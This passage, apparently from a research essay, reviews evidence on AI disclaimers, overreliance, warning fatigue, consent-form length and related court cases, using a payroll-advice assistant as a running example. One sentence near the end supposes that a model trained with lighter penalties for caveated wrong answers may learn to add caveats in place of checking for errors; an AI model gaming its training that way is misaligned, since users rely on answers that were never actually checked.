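The researchers then checked whether each participant's feedback identified the planted error. People who had answered the assumption questions overlooked errors less often than people who had answered the "what if" questions (p = 0.008), but neither group differed significantly from people who had answered no questions. The abstract's claim that the assumption questions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore supported only in comparison with the "what if" questions, which may themselves have been slightly harmful.

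The study could have missed a real benefit, because each group made only 135 to 180 judgments of faulty plans. But a second analysis, in the paper's appendix, seems to show that the assumption questions made feedback less accurate. In that analysis, 33 percent of feedback was accurate with the assumption questions and 52 percent with no questions, an odds ratio of 0.45 after adjusting for the task and for differences between participants.

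That result is probably reversed. In the raw data, accuracy was highest with the assumption questions, followed by both exercises, no questions and "what if" questions. The adjusted analysis reverses this order. It also makes the tasks with planted errors look easier than the others, although they were harder in the raw data. Counting mistakes as correct answers would explain both reversals, and the appendix at one point interprets the low figure as fewer mistakes. If so, the assumption questions raised adjusted accuracy from about 48 to 67 percent. But the paper defines the outcome as accuracy, and another test in the same appendix finds no significant difference between these two groups (p = 0.33). Until the researchers clarify how they coded the outcome, neither the apparent harm nor the apparent benefit is a sound basis for a design.

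The abstract also says that users found the "what if" questions more helpful, but in the main experiment the helpfulness ratings for the two types of question did not differ significantly. In separate interviews with 12 people, six preferred the assumption questions overall and four preferred "what if". People in the main experiment who did both exercises gave the highest ratings but were not clearly more accurate than people who did one, so the ratings are a poor guide to which design works.

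The exercise in which the model supplied possible answers worked better. This weakly suggests that users can think usefully about material a model has written, as long as they have to do something with it. The evidence is weak because the exercises also had people think about different things.

### When checking is worth the trouble

People may accept bad advice because checking it isn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the costs and benefits of engaging with a task against simply relying on the AI. A simple version of this idea is that a check is worthwhile if

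chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check finds the error × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose the payroll advice has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, acting on wrong advice would cost $5,000, and reading the contract would reveal the error nine times in ten. Reading the contract is worth $900 (0.2 × 0.9 × 5,000), which easily justifies spending ten minutes on it. If the same assistant recommends a film and a bad choice wastes $10, a check with the same probabilities is worth $1.80, and most people would reasonably skip it.

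A generic caveat can at most make the user think an error is more likely, while a specific one also makes checking easier.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people in total. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI that was usually right suggested an answer. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall.

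The highlighted route reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, which took a lot of work to solve alone, but not on small or medium ones. A list of written directions ("left, left, up") was no better than no explanation, because following it took so much effort. In a version that showed the part of the route after the wall in blue, overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw it. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

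These results support the theory, but explanations are unusually easy to check in a maze, because anyone who follows the route can see that it crosses a wall. The payroll assistant might explain that leaving the old supplier takes thirty days when the contract requires six months, and the owner would see nothing wrong with the explanation. The assistant can make such an error visible only by showing the contract.

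### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* tests this difference with ordinary factual questions. Its 308 participants saw answers with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. Half of the answers were wrong. The last column below shows the estimated accuracy if the AI were right 80 percent of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study.

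| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy with an 80%-right AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 58.1% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 66.0% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 65.1% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 68.5% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which almost none of the warnings tested elsewhere have done. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

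Adding an explanation to the sources raised users' acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong answers by 8.7. On these figures, the explanation improves decisions overall if the AI is right more than 57 percent of the time and worsens them if it is right less often. A designer who mainly wants to keep users from accepting wrong answers might leave the explanation out even when the AI is right more often than that.

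*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports that 189 of the 308 participants opened none of the source links. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who ignored the links and 20 percent when there were no links. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the links. The researchers had also confirmed that the sources were real and relevant, and dead or misleading links could lead to worse answers.

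Some wrong answers had contradictory explanations. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 83 percent of the wrong answers with consistent explanations and still accepted 70 percent of those with contradictory ones, so a visible contradiction helps people reject wrong answers. Only three explanations were contradictory, all of them for wrong answers, so the experiment can't show whether a contradiction would also make people less likely to accept a right answer.

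#### Making evidence easier to reach

If effort matters, people should read more evidence when it is easier to open. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims, with two evidence documents a click away on the same page. Participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Some saw an explanation of the verdict, some an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and some only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage.

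This time, 64 percent of participants opened both documents for every claim. In the earlier experiment, people opened at least one link only about a quarter of the time. The lower effort required is a likely reason, but the tasks also differed, since Warren and colleagues had told participants to decide whether the AI's verdict was good enough to use.

Explanations made people less likely to open all the evidence. Without one, 83 percent did, compared with 55 percent of those who saw an explanation of the uncertainty and 57 percent of those who saw an explanation of the verdict. Yet the three groups made similar decisions, using the AI's wrong verdicts 32 to 39 percent of the time and its right ones 71 to 76 percent of the time.

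The explanation of uncertainty is the closest of these to a failure analysis, because it pointed out where the evidence supported or contradicted the verdict. It neither improved decisions nor clearly harmed them. It may have saved people some reading, or the extra documents may have contained little they could use. Everyone had access to the evidence, so we can't tell from the study how much the evidence itself helped.

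The result fits Villavicencio and colleagues' earlier finding that people who saw arguments for and against an answer opened fewer links. Reading a failure analysis takes time that the reader could spend on the source, so the analysis should direct them to the relevant page rather than summarise it so fully that they see no reason to look.

### When to show the failure analysis

The evidence on timing comes from experiments that varied when people saw an AI's recommendation, explanation or questions. None showed people the same failure analysis at different times.

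| Timing | Evidence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before the recommendation | Arguments for helping people reason first, but no direct test | Users may skip ahead to the answer |
| Beside the recommendation | Sources reduced overreliance; explanations increased it | Text can replace checking |
| After the user's own judgment | Reduced overreliance in the meal experiment | Users have to do work they hoped to avoid |
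| On request | Also reduced overreliance in the meal experiment | Many people never ask |

The case for showing objections before the recommendation is mainly theoretical. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, argues that AI tools should be "pre-conclusive", helping people explore a problem and leaving the conclusion to them. For payroll, the assistant would lay out the saving, the notice period and the state of the year-to-date figures before it recommended anything. This could keep the recommendation from affecting how the owner reads the objections, but someone who asked which supplier to choose may find it evasive.

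Asking for the user's own judgment first has better support. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people made better decisions when they decided on their own before seeing the AI's recommendation. In their own study, however, this design did not differ significantly from making people click to see the recommendation or wait 30 seconds for it. Designers can therefore choose whichever of the three is most convenient, at least until a larger study finds a difference. With contrastive explanations, predicting the user's choice also worked about as well as asking for it.

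Showing material on request is the least intrusive option, but its success in the meal experiment probably won't carry over to warnings. People in that experiment had to click to get the answer they wanted, whereas clicking a button marked "See what could be wrong" would give them more work. The unopened source links suggest that many would ignore the button, and those who clicked would tend to be people who were already suspicious.

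#### A design for the payroll assistant

The payroll assistant could begin by asking, "What notice period does your contract state?" This makes the owner check the fact the recommendation depends on. If the owner doesn't have the contract to hand, the assistant can make the advice conditional on the notice period. If the owner has uploaded the contract, the assistant should display the notice clause next to the recommendation, because many people won't open a link.

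Before showing its own objections, the assistant could ask the owner to name one thing about this firm that might cause trouble. Asking for only one keeps the task easy, and the owner can mention the pension deductions before a list of objections draws their attention elsewhere. The assistant can then revise its advice. These steps combine findings from different experiments, and nobody has tested them together.

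In the experiment with factual questions, showing sources also made users take about 11 seconds longer when the AI's answer was right and 30 seconds longer when it was wrong. If the AI answered 80 of 100 questions correctly, sources would add about 25 minutes in total and lead to seven more correct decisions, or about three and a half minutes for each additional correct decision.

A compulsory 30-second pause on every answer would take 50 minutes per 100 answers. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing designs only where they are likely to improve the decision. In the earlier example, a strong warning appears on 28 of 100 answers. Pausing only on those would take 14 minutes and still cover 12 of the 20 errors.

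## What repetition, length and legal cover do to warnings

Most participants in the experiments above saw a warning in a single session. Someone who reads 20 AI answers each working day, all with the same caveat, would see it about 5,000 times a year. People often call the result warning fatigue, a term that covers several problems that need different remedies.

| Problem | What happens to the payroll owner | What might help | Source of the evidence |
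|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Stops noticing a caveat that always looks the same | Show it less often or vary its appearance | Computer security warnings |
| False alarms | Ignores the caveat because earlier ones came to nothing | Warn only when an error is fairly likely | Hospital drug alerts |
| Length and dilution | Skips a long list, or gives every risk on it equal weight | Lead with the serious risk | Consent forms and drug advertisements |
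| Misplaced reassurance | Trusts the advice more because it came with a warning | Ask for a check, not just awareness | Advertisements and paid advice |

The remedies can conflict. Varying how a caveat looks may get people to read it again, but if most of the caveats are false alarms, reading them wastes more of their time.

Almost all of this evidence comes from analogous situations, because researchers have not followed the same people through weeks of AI caveats and scored their decisions both when the advice was right and when it was wrong. *Safety Nudges* (2026) comes close to the right setting, since its participants installed a browser extension that showed risk warnings during their own conversations with ChatGPT or Claude. Everyone had a period without warnings first, so later changes could be due to different tasks or a growing awareness of the study instead of the warnings. *Safety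 Nudges* says that only longer trials can show whether people keep paying attention after the novelty wears off. Todkar blames habituation for the failure of AI disclaimers, but a single survey can't show how people's attention changes over time.

### Habituation

Habituation is responding less to something after seeing it repeatedly. People can become habituated to a warning without deciding to ignore it. Schneier (2015), in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, quotes a brain-imaging study by Anderson, Vance and colleagues in which activity in visual processing centres dropped sharply after people saw a warning for the second time.

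*Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, followed 15 people through a working week. Each day, participants lay in a scanner and saw 40 security warnings four times each. The average number of times their eyes settled on a warning, a measure of attention, fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, it fell by about a quarter with each repeat, or 0.76 over three repeats. Participants regained only about half of that loss, 0.37, by the next day.

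The same researchers then ran a three-week experiment in which 102 students installed apps on their own phones. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions, such as deleting their photos, that meant they should refuse an app. They saw fewer than five permission warnings a day. The share of risky apps they refused fell from 87 to 55 percent with a standard warning, and from 87 to 76 percent with one that looked different each time.

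At the end, the students still rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6.0 on a seven-point scale. Some may have learned that nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app, but that was equally true in both groups, so it doesn't explain the 21-point gap between them.

A model can write a different caveat for every answer, but new wording alone may not keep users reading. The standard warning in this experiment also listed different permissions for each app, and only its look stayed the same. Vance and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession. When its message changed, only 14 percent noticed at once. Users could therefore miss a specific caveat if it always appears in the same grey box or always opens with "Keep in mind". Habituation can also spread from ordinary notifications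 to warnings that resemble them, so users may overlook a caveat that looks like a routine tip even the first time they see it.

Showing warnings less often may help. After a break of a day or more, the students had about 2.2 times the odds of refusing a risky app, but this result comes from a one-sided test and would narrowly miss the usual significance threshold in a two-sided one. Changing the design doesn't fully solve the problem, since refusals still fell by 11 points in three weeks with 16 versions of the warning, half of them animated.

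### False alarms

People may also ignore a warning because they have learned from experience that it is usually wrong. Years of evidence on this come from hospital software that interrupts doctors when they order a drug that might interact with another, trigger an allergy or duplicate a prescription.

Doctors dismiss most of these alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode 46 to 96 percent of alerts. Many of the overrides were sensible, for example because the patient had already tolerated the combination. But the share of interaction-alert overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 0 to 95 percent, so an override rate alone can't show whether doctors are careless or the alerts are poor.

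*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug interaction alerts from a system designed to limit unimportant warnings. Doctors and other prescribers accepted 40 percent of the alerts and overrode the rest. Reviewers checked 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 68 percent appropriate. If that rate held for all prescribers, they would accept 40 of every 100 alerts, override 41 appropriately and override 19 inappropriately. Some of the inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of a dangerous fall in blood pressure, so people who are usually right to ignore an alert can still miss a serious one.

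Prescribers may override most alerts even when they are labelled severe. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers at one hospital overrode 88 percent of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2 percent of cases. Half of all the alerts were for one combination of two kinds of blood thinner, so the hospital could have prevented many interruptions by refining one rule.

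Actual harm is rarer still. *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms* reports that 200 (0.5 percent) of 37,229 potential interactions at five Australian hospitals harmed a patient. The other 99.5 percent were not necessarily trivial, because staff may have prevented harm in some cases by monitoring patients.

#### Removing the weaker alerts

The obvious remedy is to show fewer alerts. Knight, Maygers and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, studied a Baltimore hospital that switched off intermediate-severity alerts and kept only the severe ones. Staff then cancelled 3.9 percent of orders that triggered a single interaction alert, up from 2.1 percent before the change.

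That increase might not mean staff read the severe alerts more carefully. Staff cancelled 398 of 19,217 such orders in the five months before the change and 175 of 4,461 in the five months after. If they had always cancelled 3.9 percent of orders with severe alerts and 1.5 percent of the rest, removing the weaker alerts would have produced the whole increase. Staff didn't become more responsive to other kinds of alerts. They accepted 7.7 percent of duplicate-drug alerts both before and after the change, and their acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4 to 17.9 percent.

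In a trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, patients received 12 percent fewer high-risk drug combinations when the software warned only about interactions that were high-risk in intensive care. Four of the units had no interaction alerts before the trial, so part of the benefit may have come from adding alerts there rather than from removing alerts about lower-risk interactions in the other five.

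*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tried to distinguish the effects of overload and false alarms from those of habituation. It compared 112 clinicians who had received over a million reminders about tests, vaccines and other recommended care. For each extra reminder per visit, clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance also fell by 10 percent for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. But when the clinics introduced six new reminders, acceptance did not show the steady decline over the following months that habituation would predict.

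These results favour overload and false alarms as the explanation, at least in those clinics. However, the first two findings come from comparing clinicians with one another, and those who receive more reminders may differ in other ways. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks, so habituation can affect doctors too.

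Even alerts that change behaviour may not improve outcomes. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight studies with 43,413 patients. Alerts roughly doubled the odds of a change in prescribing, but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted. The margin of error for harmful interactions runs from a 44 percent reduction in the odds to a 34 percent increase, so the alerts may still have a useful benefit.

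#### Better models produce more false alarms

This problem will grow for AI caveats as models improve. The warning described earlier appears on 60 percent of wrong answers and 20 percent of right ones. If the model is right 80 percent of the time, 57 percent of its warnings are false alarms. If the warning keeps appearing at the same rates, the share of false alarms rises to 86 percent when the model is right 95 percent of the time, and to 97 percent when it is right 99 percent of the time.

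A user who has checked 30 warnings and found one error will probably stop checking, even though a warning still means the odds of an error are three times as high. Developers therefore need to make warnings more selective as their models improve, or save them for decisions where a mistake is serious enough to justify many checks that find nothing.

### Length and dilution

Before joining a medical study, people sign a consent form that explains its risks, but many don't read it. *Interactive Informed Consent* describes a study by Baren and colleagues in a hospital emergency department, where 1,312 people agreed to take part in a survey. Only 53 percent read the two-page consent form at all, and most of those spent less than a minute on it.

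Online, people may read even less. In *Impact of Open Data Policies on Consent to Participate*, a sample of 38 people spent an average of 26 seconds on a form of about 500 words, which would take about two minutes to read at a normal speed. In the main study, some forms said that the researchers would share the data openly, but this seems to have made little difference to what most readers remembered. Of the people who received that version, 36.7 percent recalled such a policy, compared with 34 percent of those whose form didn't mention one.

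Shortening a consent form doesn't guarantee that more people will read it. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Short and Standard-Length Consent Forms* found that 53 percent of people with a short form and 47 percent with a standard one said they had read at least half of it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

A shorter form doesn't always improve understanding either. Grady, Touloumi and colleagues (2017), in *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, randomly assigned 154 sites of an HIV treatment trial to use either a standard form of 5,927 words or a concise one of 1,821. Among the 4,229 people who answered the survey, 82 percent with the standard form and 80 percent with the concise one understood how the trial would assign their treatment, which was not a detectable difference.

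Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, had a more positive result. They asked 334 people to imagine joining a stroke study and gave each of them one of three forms:

| Form | Words | Questions answered correctly | Felt well informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 7,080 | 65.7% | 93.2% |
| Medium | 3,941 | 79.3% | 96.2% |
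| Short | 1,376 | 69.3% | 95.9% |

The medium form used simpler language than the long one and presented risks in tables, so its advantage may have had little to do with length. But the short form was just as simple, and people understood less from it, probably because it left out information they needed. The two trials' results may differ because Grady and colleagues simplified the language much less. Staff in their trial also explained the study in person, often for an hour or more, which may have made up for a poor form.

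As with the Social Security explanations, people's own ratings were a poor guide, since nearly everyone felt well informed whichever form they had read. The survey also used a timer on each page to encourage reading, so the trial may overstate how much people learn when they are free to skim or skip text, as chatbot users are.

#### Ten risks of unequal weight

Someone who reads every word of a warning can still misjudge the overall risk. US television advertisements for prescription drugs typically list common minor side effects along with the serious ones. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements*, ran six experiments with about 3,000 people. Participants judged a drug's side effects less severe overall, and the drug more attractive, when the list included minor side effects than when it named only the serious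 ones.

This makes sense if people average the risks instead of adding them up. If a reader rates a stroke at 9 out of 10 for severity and a dry mouth at 1, the average falls from 9 to 5 when the advertisement mentions both, even though a drug that can cause both is worse than one that can cause only a stroke.

Suppose the payroll assistant lists ten risks. A long notice period has a 20 percent chance of costing $5,000, and each of the other nine problems has a 2 percent chance of costing $500. The expected loss is $1,000 for the notice period and $10 for each of the others. Listing the nine minor risks adds 9 percent to the total expected loss but cuts the average per risk from $1,000 to $109. If the owner has time to look into three of the ten and picks them at random, they have only a 30 percent chance of checking the notice period in the contract.

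The assistant should therefore start with the notice period, give its likely cost and leave out most of the rest. This assumes that the model can identify the most important risk, and the forecasting studies suggest that models often can't. A developer could at least keep a model from padding its list to a round number. Researchers have not yet tested whether dilution occurs with AI-written lists, but they could easily do so by showing people the same advice with either one serious risk or that risk and nine minor ones.

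### Warnings that reassure

A warning's effect can change between when people read it and when they act. Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013), in *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, showed smokers an advertisement for an unfamiliar brand of cigarettes, with or without a health warning. Smokers who saw the warning bought fewer cigarettes if they expected delivery the next day, but more if they expected it in three months.

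The researchers attribute this to people thinking about distant events in more general terms. The particular harm then matters less to them, and the impression that the seller was honest matters more. A payroll owner who reads the advice in March and signs in June might likewise forget the notice clause but remember that the assistant was open about its limits.

The AI experiments described earlier measured trust soon after people saw a disclaimer, so they can't rule out a later rise in trust. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same advice and caveat, then asking half to decide immediately and half to decide a month later.

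Disclosing a conflict of interest can also change how the adviser behaves. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in jars they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had a closer look sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate, others when they were high. In one group, the estimators knew that their advisers earned more for high estimates.

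| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | About $16 | About $14 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| High estimates, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

When their conflict of interest was disclosed, advisers exaggerated by about $4 more. Estimators discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3, but this didn't make up for the extra exaggeration, so they would have been better off not knowing about the conflict. The advisers may have felt that disclosure gave them moral permission to exaggerate, or they may have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount their advice.

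A disclaimer may ease the conscience of people who pass on a model's advice, though it probably doesn't make the model exaggerate in the same way. An accountant who forwards the payroll advice to a client with the note "AI-generated, please check" may feel less need to check it first. Training could have a similar effect on the model if developers penalise wrong answers less when they include a caveat, because the model may then learn to add caveats rather than look for errors. No study has directly tested either effect in AI advice.

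### When repeated warnings work

Product warnings increase safe behaviour on average, according to *Do Product Warnings Increase Safe Behavior?* (Cox, Wogalter and colleagues, 1997), which pooled experiments comparing people who saw a warning with people who did not. *Meta-Analyses of the Effectiveness of Warning Labels* (Argo and Main, 2004) found that different features matter at different stages. For example, vivid design helps a warning attract attention, whereas the effort of complying affects whether people act on it. A bright red caveat might therefore get the payroll owner's attention but go unheeded if finding the contract takes an hour.

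Warnings can still work after many repetitions. In a 2016 trial, *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, Brewer and colleagues put either picture warnings or text-only warnings on the packs of 2,149 American smokers for four weeks. By the end, 40 percent of those with pictures had tried to quit, compared with 34 percent of those with text. Smokers see their packs many times a day, so the pictures evidently kept some of their effect despite the repetition.

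In these successful cases, general caution helps, because wearing goggles is sensible every time someone uses a corrosive cleaner and quitting is good for every smoker. General caution about AI advice, however, also leads people to reject right answers, so an AI caveat can change behaviour as much as a cigarette warning and still make decisions worse. The closest equivalent to "wear goggles" is asking the user to make a quick check that is worthwhile whether or not the advice is right, such as reading the notice clause before signing.

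#### Warnings on almost everything

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, has made warnings nearly universal. Businesses with at least ten employees must warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals that the state links to cancer or reproductive harm, unless the exposure is low enough to be exempt. Notices appear in parking garages, in hotels, on furniture and in many other places.

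California's Proposition 65 makes it safer for a business to warn too much than too little. A business that leaves out a required warning can be fined up to $2,500 a day, and private citizens can sue and keep a quarter of the penalty. An unnecessary warning carries no comparable penalty and may cost less than testing the product. In 2018, a judge ruled against coffee sellers who had not warned customers about acrylamide, a chemical that forms when beans roast. The state exempted coffee the next year.

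A label found on so many products gives shoppers little help in choosing between them, much like a caveat on 95 of every 100 answers. The law can still protect people who never read a label, because some manufacturers have removed listed chemicals to avoid having to warn. "AI can make mistakes" puts no such pressure on developers, because it costs them almost nothing to display and customers can't avoid it by switching to a competitor that displays the same sentence.

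### Whom the warning serves

A warning can protect the organisation that issues it without helping the reader. Emanuel and colleagues list preoccupation with legal protection among the reasons that better consent forms have not spread. Review boards often insist on their own standard wording, which averages 463 words and is too difficult for many adults to read. People online spent 26 seconds on an entire form that was only slightly longer.

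AI disclaimers sometimes protect companies. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. In 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because its warnings about errors made it unreasonable to take the output as fact. The journalist had also checked the claim and didn't believe it, and the court gave other reasons for its decision, so the case doesn't show that a disclaimer is enough by itself.

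In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), by contrast, the airline lost. Its chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after his grandmother's death, that customers could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. The reply linked to a page that said the airline did not allow such claims after travel. Blanchard and colleagues note that the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity, and held the airline responsible even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

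The decision came from a small claim in British Columbia, doesn't bind other courts, and didn't depend on a disclaimer in the chatbot. It still matters for the design of failure analyses, because the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. An organisation that gives advice and links to a source that contradicts it can't safely assume that the link shifts the risk to the user.

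Professionals who use AI have even less protection. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge sanctioned lawyers who had filed citations invented by ChatGPT. In *Zhang v. Chen* (2024), a Canadian court ordered a lawyer to pay costs and review all her files after she submitted fabricated cases in a child custody dispute. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the courts treated these as failures of professional verification rather than excusable errors by a tool. By May 2026, a public database listed 1,434 cases involving AI hallucinations. That total doesn't prove that warnings fail, because nobody knows how many lawyers saw a warning and checked their citations.

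Companies can also undermine their own warnings. Blanchard and colleagues point out that an organisation may display a disclaimer while its marketing presents the same system as reliable. DoNotPay, for example, advertised its chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order that included a $193,000 penalty because the company could not substantiate the claim. If a payroll company advertises "expert advice in seconds" and puts "check important information" in small type underneath, a business owner has to decide which message to believe, and the company has paid people to make the advertisement convincing.
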